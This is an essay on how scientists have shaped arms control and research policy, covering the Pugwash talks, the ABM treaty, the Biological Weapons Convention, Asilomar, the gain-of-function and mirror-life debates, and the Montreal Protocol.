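In the 1950s, American and Soviet scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear strategy until the Pugwash Conferences began in 1957. The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein and were named after the Nova Scotia village where the first one met. Participants did not represent their governments, so they could explore ideas without committing anyone. The Soviet government chose and monitored its delegation, hoping to use the meetings for propaganda. But the conferences led to friendships and smaller meetings, including a study group run by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

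That group met in Moscow for three days in December 1967. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the Soviet scientists' agenda included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin". The Americans said that the United States was putting several warheads on each missile because of Soviet work on defences. One of them, George Rathjens, admitted that this might be an overreaction. His colleague Jack Ruina warned that the Soviet Union might see these missiles as preparation for a first strike, although the United States had developed them to get past defences.

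Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet academician, disagreed that defences had led to the new warheads. His practical influence came from chairing the scientific council of the state commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry. He later joined the Soviet delegation at the official talks. Henry Kissinger, one of the Americans in the room, was then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. He later helped negotiate the 1972 treaty as Nixon's national security adviser.

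Some in Moscow doubted that the talks would succeed. Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. The two countries signed one during the war, in May 1972, so their leaders must have wanted it more than he realised.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one with 100 interceptors. An agreement signed alongside the treaty froze the number of long-range missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

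### Whether scientists persuaded the Soviet leaders

In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case that scientists changed policy. Using Russian archives and interviews with people from both sides, he argues that American scientists convinced influential Soviet colleagues, who then convinced their leaders. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani tested each step of this argument against Evangelista's evidence.

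There is good evidence that scientists changed one another's minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the case against missile defence. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he was more sympathetic, according to two Americans who saw him before and after. The argument would have been unfamiliar to him, since the Soviet military still planned to strike first if it expected an attack.

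It is harder to establish whether Soviet scientists influenced their leaders. They knew the country's leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and other senior officials, or worked for people who did. Government officials came to the December 1967 meeting, and the leadership noticed when a scientist and a military officer on the Soviet delegation disagreed about missile defence at a conference earlier that year. But Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed to the leaders directly, though such a secretive government may have left no record of those conversations. In a report he drafted in 1972, Millionshchikov credited the treaty to the informal discussions, but he had run many of them himself.

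A Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev (2023), describes another route in his memoirs. His superior at the foreign ministry, Kirill Novikov, thought that an effective defence was virtually impossible and that trying to build one would provoke a larger American arsenal. American officials also began to suggest a mutual ban in 1964. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, seems to have made the first approach over lunch with the Soviet ambassador that January. The ambassador recalled, in a passage quoted in PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024), that Foster said a major system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

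Timerbaev collected these approaches, including some made through Pugwash scientists. In late 1965 or early 1966 he drafted a request for the Soviet leadership to order a study of the question. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed it at once but crossed out the three-month deadline. Shchukin then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him, with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defence. In March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador to explore an agreement anyway, provided it also covered offensive missiles. In June 1967 the Soviet prime minister still argued against limits on defence when he met Johnson and McNamara in New Jersey.

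Timerbaev was also a participant, and his account gives his own ministry a large role. But in it, Pugwash looks like one of several channels through which the same argument reached Moscow. Novikov understood the argument and had access to the minister, and Timerbaev does not say that Novikov got it from Pugwash.

### The realist explanation

A realist would say that neither country gave up much. Missile defences were expensive and both sides doubted that they would work, so the treaty let them save money at little risk. In the earlier game between two states, this is the case where a state gains too little from racing against a rival that holds back for it to be worthwhile.

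Later events fit this explanation. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly. Rani doubts that it would have grown much faster without the treaty, and thinks neither country would have built a large defence in the next few years anyway.

Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had already lost faith in the technology or that they still had some hope for it. If they had lost faith, they would have agreed to the limits whatever the scientists told them about the arms race, but otherwise the scientists' argument may have been crucial. Rani still counts the treaty as a major success for Pugwash, which seems generous given this uncertainty. The case was also chosen because it looked like one of the best results unofficial talks had ever produced, so it is a poor guide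 to what such talks usually achieve.

Cost and technical doubt do not fully explain the treaty either. If both countries had been sure that defences were useless, each could have stopped building and let the other waste its money. They wanted a treaty because each feared that the other's defence might work well enough to matter, and this fear was central to the scientists' argument. Political leaders also could not judge for themselves whether one missile could hit another, so their doubts probably came from scientists. Scientists may therefore have mattered more as advisers on what was feasible than as advocates of arms control.

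The leaders could sign for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty lasted because people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side could all support it. The treaty is therefore a weaker test of realism than Belfield hoped when he offered it as an example of great powers giving up something valuable.

### How long the gains lasted

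After President Reagan called for a national missile defence in 1983, Soviet scientists used the same kind of argument. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US Scientists Helped End the Cold War*, they advised their government not to copy his programme and to rely on much cheaper ways of defeating it. Their influence depended on the Soviet system. Evangelista (1995) found in *The paradox of state strength* that, after 1989, campaigners in Moscow were freer to promote their policies but less able to get them adopted. When a few leaders made all the decisions, a few well-connected scientists could do a great deal, but they could lose their access when those leaders left. American scientists also lost access in 1973, when Nixon abolished the White House science committee after some of its members had publicly opposed his programmes.

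The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from countries such as North Korea. The treaty had lasted thirty years, nineteen of them after Reagan's speech, but it ended when the United States wanted a limited defence and no longer feared Russia's reaction. The scientists' prediction of larger offensive forces was only partly right. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American defences, but Russia then had fewer long-range warheads deployed than in 2002.

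| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | In force |
| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Interceptors and their sites | Numbers of warheads | Ended in 2002 |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | Designing weapons without explosions | Never took effect |
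| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range weapons | Stored and short-range warheads | Expired in February |

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump let it expire without trying to negotiate a successor and rejected Putin's offer to keep to its main limits in the meantime. His administration wanted a new agreement that included China, but no negotiations had begun by December.

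The agreement that required the least of the great powers has lasted longest, as a realist would expect. An idealist can point out that the 1972 treaty stayed in force for more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, and that both countries kept to limits on their largest weapons for long periods. But with so few agreements, it is hard to tell whether the institutions made the states keep their promises or the states had no strong reason to break them.

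The leaders of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks. In September, Putin's spokesman had said that replacing New START would take long and meticulous negotiations between experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The three countries have met regularly with Britain and France since 2010 to discuss nuclear matters, but the Arms Control Association says those talks have produced no tangible results on arms control.

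## Scientists and biological risk, from weapons to mirror life

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a month before they agreed to limit missile defences. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Biologists had campaigned for such a ban, and one of them, Matthew Meselson of Harvard, had a friend who worked in the White House.

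### Nixon gives up germ weapons

President Nixon had already ended the American programme in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty. Meselson and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had been colleagues at Harvard. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) says that the two ran into each other at an airport and discussed the subject, and that Meselson had earlier encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. Meselson also wrote policy papers and circulated them privately while the government was deciding what to do.

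Officials had their own reasons to review the weapons programmes. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for an immediate review, and Kissinger then recommended one to Nixon, according to summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The review began on 28 May 1969. On 30 October, Kissinger chaired a meeting on its results with representatives of the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House science office, according to the minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Nixon announced his decision on 25 November.

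A realist would say that Nixon gave up germ weapons because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little use for them. He told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone attacked the United States with germ weapons, it would answer with nuclear weapons. He also asked for nothing in return for abandoning germ weapons, which supports this explanation. When he later gave up a missile defence system that he thought the Soviet Union feared, he did so as part of a trade.

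*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests two other motives. Secret field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, and planners feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Nixon could imply that the weapons were not worth having by renouncing them. His government also faced heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam, and renouncing germ weapons was an easy way to answer some of it. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, according to the National Security Archive.

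Meselson's influence is easier to see in the decision on toxins that followed. The November announcement left it unclear whether the army could keep working on toxins, which are poisons made by living things. A plant that grows bacteria for their toxins looks much like one that grows them as weapons, so foreign governments might not have believed the programme was over. In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper called *What Policy for Toxins?*, and in February Nixon gave up toxin weapons too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits him alone for that second decision. This is probably too generous, since officials also studied the question. But the question was narrow and technical, and few people cared about it. A well-placed expert can make the most difference on questions like that.

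### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders also had a large nuclear arsenal but drew the opposite conclusion. Within two years of signing the convention, they set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid military research. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. One of its main promoters was the scientist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who persuaded the leadership that the new molecular biology could produce better weapons.

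This weakens the realist explanation of Nixon's decision. If biological weapons were plainly useless to a nuclear power, the United States and the Soviet Union should both have given them up. Their value was a matter of opinion, which experts helped to shape in both governments. Ovchinnikov's success also fits the pattern of the 1940s, when leaders listened most readily to scientists who offered them more power.

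The convention gave other countries no good way to discover the programme. It has no inspectors, and a government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government consulted Meselson, a distinguished scientist who wanted the treaty to work, and without an inspection to rely on, he came to think that explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team that went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, which indicated that the anthrax had come from there.

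A treaty without verification may still have value. American officials suspected from 1980 that the Soviet Union was cheating, but did not restart their own weapons programme. Inspection would matter more to a government in the middle range of the earlier game, which holds back only if it is sure that its rival will too. Negotiators spent years drafting inspection rules for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose companies' secrets.

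### Biologists halt their own experiments

Biologists have more control over dangers from their own laboratories, because they can stop the work without persuading a president. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that this work might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other involved DNA from viruses, including some that cause cancer in animals. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

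About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the recombinant DNA research that had been paused under a seven-month moratorium, with stricter precautions for experiments with a higher estimated danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

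In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed most of them over the next several years as no harm appeared. A version of the rules still applies, though in August 2026 the agency published a draft policy to replace them (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

The main criticism of Asilomar is that the people who judged the danger of the research were the ones who wanted to do it. The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments there for several months while a panel of residents heard from both sides. The panel let the work go ahead with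 a few extra precautions, which suggests that the scientists had judged the danger reasonably but could have involved the public without much harm to their research.

Nobody knows whether the precautions prevented an accident. The moratorium was also unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the pause delayed them by only months, and anyone who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results. Researchers also had a selfish reason to restrain themselves, since Congress might otherwise have regulated them. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none.

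### Making pathogens more transmissible

Biologists could not settle their next large dispute among themselves. In 2011 two research groups announced that they had altered a bird flu virus, H5N1, so that it could pass between mammals. They hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus might start one. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work in January 2012 to allow time for discussion and resumed it a year later. The US government issued new rules in February 2013, but the argument continued.

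The critics made headway in the summer of 2014, after a run of accidents in government laboratories. In June the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax. In July it disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out flu samples contaminated with H5N1. The same month, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington.

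On 14 July a group of scientists, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for a halt to experiments that could create new pandemic viruses until someone had properly weighed the risks. More than 300 people eventually signed. Another group of scientists organised to defend the research. In October the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza or two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten.

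None of the accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more transmissible, and nobody fell ill. They showed little about the danger of those experiments, except that careful institutions make mistakes. Lipsitch and others had been making their case for two years before the accidents, but the funding had continued. The accidents best explain why the government acted in 2014. It probably acted on this kind of research, instead of only tightening safety in its own laboratories, because of the critics' campaign.

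Experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated in 2014 that each laboratory working on such a flu virus had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the 2011 experiments, replied that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years. Estimates this far apart could justify either a ban or no restriction at all.

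The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH announced that it would fund such work again if a government panel approved each project. Critics complained that the panel met in secret and reviewed very few projects. A broader policy issued in May 2024 pleased people on both sides. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus, though he wanted more openness. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who had warned against impeding useful research, also welcomed it but cautioned that much would depend on how officials interpreted it.

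### US policy in 2026

The 2024 policy never took effect. President Trump signed an order replacing it on 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order required officials to cut off funds for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, and to write new rules within 120 days. They missed that deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on drafts of the rules, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

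On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) barred federal agencies from funding research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it to resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. An independent board will review borderline proposals. Researchers who fail to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not apply to laboratories that take no federal money, and in most cases it does not cover work done purely on computers, including the design of new pathogens.

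The board was due by mid-October and detailed guidance by mid-November. Projects that agencies suspended under the 2025 order must wait for both. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the controversy, reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is an odd main target for a pandemic policy because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

Lipsitch and Gronvall, who had disagreed for a decade, both criticized the policy. Lipsitch said it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall thought its purpose was to frighten researchers away from infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that its broad wording would hamper the country's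 response to future outbreaks. The threat of losing five years' funding gives scientists a strong reason to drop any project that the policy might cover.

The critics of 2014 now have a stricter ban than they asked for, but it came mostly from the politics of the pandemic and owes little to them. According to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025), the order grew out of the administration's theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Its final text does not closely follow the expert advice of either side.

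### A warning about something that does not exist

Scientists warned about mirror life before anyone could create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of parts with the opposite handedness. It could not evolve from existing life, which would have to reverse every part at once. Someone would have to build it, which is probably 10 to 30 years away.

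Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed versions of those in natural life. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and might respond only weakly to reversed ones. Viruses and other microbes that keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack a mirror bacterium. It could find some food, because certain nutrients are identical to their mirror images. At worst, it would spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in many kinds of plants and animals, including people. Drugs might save some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and field. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they don't claim it would happen.

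According to Think Global Health, the 38 authors came from ten countries and included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some had spent years working towards mirror life, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. One was the geneticist George Church. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Church and the writer Ed Regis had earlier promoted mirror life as safe because it would not interact with the rest of nature. The 2024 group thought that this separateness could instead make it dangerous.

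A 1992 letter to the journal *Science*, quoted in Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025), said that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack by normal life. Funders in the United States, Europe and China still supported mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. Unlike the earlier warning, the one in 2024 had a long technical report behind it, famous names, and a clear request. Adamala and colleagues asked funders not to fund the creation of mirror bacteria and governments to consider laws against it. They asked for no new limits on making most individual mirror molecules, which may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

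### Objections to the warning

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the danger is exaggerated. He told BBC Science Focus, for its article *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*, that some small mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals. Several common antibiotics should also work on mirror bacteria, and he expects chemists could make mirror versions of others. He considers drug-resistant germs a bigger threat.

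These are good reasons to doubt that a mirror bacterium would kill most people it infected. They apply less to wild plants and animals, which nobody would treat with antibiotics. The low value of mirror bacteria also matters. Suppose building them would bring $10 billion in benefits and the worst case would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst case would then be enough to justify not building them. To justify building them, Perrin would have to be almost certain that the worst case would not happen, and his evidence does not support that much confidence.

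Experts outside the original group are unsure. At a workshop in Washington in September 2025, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants said that significant evidence was missing on how immune systems would react and whether mirror cells could survive in nature. One thought it too early to choose ways of reducing the risk. In a survey of professionals who might carry out or regulate such research, described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, 27 per cent supported an immediate ban on attempts to create mirror life, 31 per cent opposed one and 42 per cent were unsure. But 80 per cent thought that governments should already be considering rules. Researchers can settle some of the uncertainty by testing how animals respond to mirror molecules, without building anything alive.

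### Who has acted on mirror life

Funders acted first, and several in the United States have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The World Health Organization published its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* in February 2026, and a month later the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In Japan, scientists who build artificial cells held a symposium on how to regulate mirror life, as *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports. The American rules of July 2026 went further, with a footnote that adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research that federal agencies may not fund. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September, 虎嗅网 noted.

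Some of this activity reflects the authors' own organising. Eleven of them advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. The American footnote also appears in a policy that the White House wrote mainly because of Covid-19. Even so, the case for expert influence is stronger here than for the 2014 funding pause. No accident had frightened the public, no political party had taken up the cause, and earlier, scattered warnings had not stopped the funding. Without the scientists' advocacy, mirror organisms would probably not have entered a federal policy within twenty months.

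The experts were also asking for little. No company sells mirror bacteria, no army is known to want them, and the scientists most likely to build them had signed the warning. As at Asilomar, the restrictions fell largely on the people asking for them. No research group is known to be trying to create mirror life, so the rules have not yet been tested.

Restraint will mean giving up more once useful research comes close to creating mirror life. The main dispute is over ribosomes, which make proteins inside cells. A mirror ribosome could help to manufacture drugs, but it would also be an important step towards a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 2024 authors, told BBC Science Focus that rules should draw the line well before the final bad outcome, because a line just before it leaves no room for a small breach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code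 of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, and regulating important technologies later.

Others have suggested a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if researchers never put one into a living or synthetic cell. A legal limit on the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell would be easier to enforce than that condition, because officials could check companies' orders.

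## Scientific consensus in the ozone and climate treaties

Mirror bacteria are easy to give up because nobody makes them. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer in the 1970s were asking the world to give up chemicals that companies were selling by the hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year. The chemicals were only suspected of harming the ozone layer, and nobody had yet seen any damage. Governments eventually banned almost all of them. They have done much less about climate change, although climate scientists agree just as firmly.

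Peter Haas tried to explain such differences in a 2004 article, *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* He thought scientists should agree among themselves before politicians get involved, because officials distrust findings that seem to come from one side of an argument. The findings must also be what he called usable knowledge, meaning that officials find them credible, believe a fair process produced them, and receive them in time to act. Even then, officials seldom ask for advice until a well-publicised shock convinces them they do not understand the problem.

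Haas based this on a comparison of environmental treaties. Treaties tended to grow stricter and to follow scientific findings about the pollution where independent scientists had agreed on the problem and gained some influence within government. Elsewhere, governments mostly settled for what the least willing of them would accept.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because governments decide how much independence to give their scientists. A government that fears a scientific panel's findings has more reason to control it than one that already wants to act. An independent panel may therefore be a sign of political will rather than a cause of it. Scientists may also agree sooner about simple problems, which are often cheaper to solve. Later research has done little to settle this. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's 1992 introduction to the idea,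 but few that tested the idea. Haas accepted in 1992 that experts' influence depends heavily on the distribution of power between countries.

### Action on spray cans before the science was settled

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Manufacturers liked these gases because they do not burn, poison people or react with much. Because CFCs are so stable, they do not break down in the lower atmosphere and instead drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light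 reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

This was a prediction, but the damage had already begun. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* uses computer simulations to reconstruct the early losses. In the upper stratosphere, the decline from 1950 to 1964 was about eleven times as large as natural variation would explain, though nobody at the time had the instruments to detect it.

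Officials responded quickly. The UN's weather agency issued its first global statement on the danger in 1975, according to WMO (2025). In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

These bans do not fit Haas's account well, because scientists were still far from agreeing on the size of the danger. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. Its estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979 and fell to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. There was also no known ozone hole yet to cause alarm.

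Manufacturers could easily replace the CFCs in spray cans with a pump or a cheaper gas, and many shoppers had already stopped buying cans that contained CFCs. The American government still allowed CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, where there was no good substitute. The scientific advice was the same for all these uses, since a CFC molecule does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the difference in policy is strong evidence that cost mattered.

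### The road to Montreal

Progress then stopped for several years. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. In the first treaty talks, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFCs in spray cans, as they had already done. The European Community wanted a limit on production capacity, which it had already adopted, and its factories were still running below capacity. The two sides could agree only on the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which required no cuts.

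Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s, a decline unlike any that models had predicted.

An international assessment with contributions from about 150 scientists followed in early 1986. It estimated that if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 level, the world would lose about 9 per cent of its ozone by the second half of the twenty-first century. That September, an American industry group and then DuPont said they would accept international limits. DuPont thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

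The companies also had reasons besides the science to change their position. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which then had to decide by 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. If American producers had to face limits anyway, they wanted their European competitors to face them too. Some Europeans suspected that DuPont already had a substitute and wanted a treaty to create demand for it. DuPont still needed several years to bring one to market, so this motive explains at most a small part of the change.

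On 16 September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve the use of five CFCs by 1999, with ten extra years for poorer countries. The assessment helped convince the negotiators that they needed to cut CFCs, but they settled the size of the cut by bargaining. The United States had opened the talks by proposing cuts of up to 95 per cent, the Europeans had wanted little more than a freeze, and they compromised on half. Scientists had not recommended that figure, and the EPA had calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 85 per cent just to stop CFCs from building up in the atmosphere.

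### What the Antarctic finding changed

People often describe the treaty as a response to the ozone hole. The order of events makes this doubtful.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | Farman's team publishes the Antarctic finding |
| September 1986 | American producers accept international limits |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
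| 30 September 1987 | Scientists announce aircraft measurements linking the hole to chlorine |
| March 1988 | An expert panel reports ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | Governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

When diplomats met in Montreal, scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine, unusual winds or the sun had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately set the hole aside and relied on models of the whole ozone layer.

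The ozone hole may still have influenced negotiators through alarm. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses* that it made them more willing to accept precautions, even though they officially ignored it. This is plausible, since they saw the same news coverage as everyone else, but hard to prove. Even without the hole, there would probably have been new American limits and pressure for a treaty, because the lawsuit had put the EPA on a timetable. In that case, a weaker or later treaty seems more likely than none.

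The hole had a clearer effect after 1987. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify large cuts. On 15 March, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over North America and Europe, and that CFCs had probably caused the Antarctic hole. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, too soon for a change in the cost of substitutes to explain the decision. In 1990, governments turned the 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Haas's account fits this period much better than it fits the earlier ones, because strict rules followed a public shock and a firm scientific explanation.

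### A bargain for the United States

A realist might say that the scientists were lucky to find a problem that the most powerful country wanted to solve. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States had cut CFCs without other countries, it would have paid the same and gained about $1.4 trillion. These totals depend on a low discount rate, but the benefits of acting alone would have covered the costs even if the EPA had overstated them 65-fold. In the two-state game described earlier, this is the case where restraint is best whatever the other side does.

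The treaty was also easy to organise. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont got only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them. The CFC makers were the companies best placed to sell the substitutes, so a ban did not threaten to put them out of business.

Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the protocol. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, products that contained them. Suppose a country would save $20 million a year by continuing to use CFCs, but would lose $1 million a year in trade for each 1 per cent of the world market that belonged to the protocol. It would do best to stay out until members made up 20 per cent of the market, and then join. The protocol could not take effect until it included countries that used two-thirds of the world's CFCs, and by then this country would be losing $67 million a year in trade if it stayed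 out.

This was not enough for China and India, which had large home markets and wanted cheap refrigerators. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the rich countries had set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change.

These conditions probably explain why the treaty was so strict and why nearly every country complied. But the government could not have known its own interest without the scientists, since banning CFCs had no apparent benefit before 1974. The EPA's $3.6 trillion figure came from estimates of how much ozone CFCs would destroy and how many cancers would follow.

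### Recovery, and what the treaty left out

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, whereas the real ozone layer is recovering.

The 2066 date for Antarctic recovery comes from the most recent complete scientific assessment, from 2022, which also projected ozone recovery by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

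After a mild year in 2025, the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica, which kept the air inside cold enough for chlorine to destroy more ozone. The hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres, and Newman estimates that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) separated recovery from the effects of weather by looking for the pattern, by month and altitude, that falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals should produce, and they found it in the satellite record.

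The treaty has one large gap, which allows factories to use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators thought that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would shrink. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that both assumptions were wrong. The use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At that rate, the leaks would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, from around 2066 to 2073. These dates evidently rest on a stricter measure of recovery than WMO's date of 2040.

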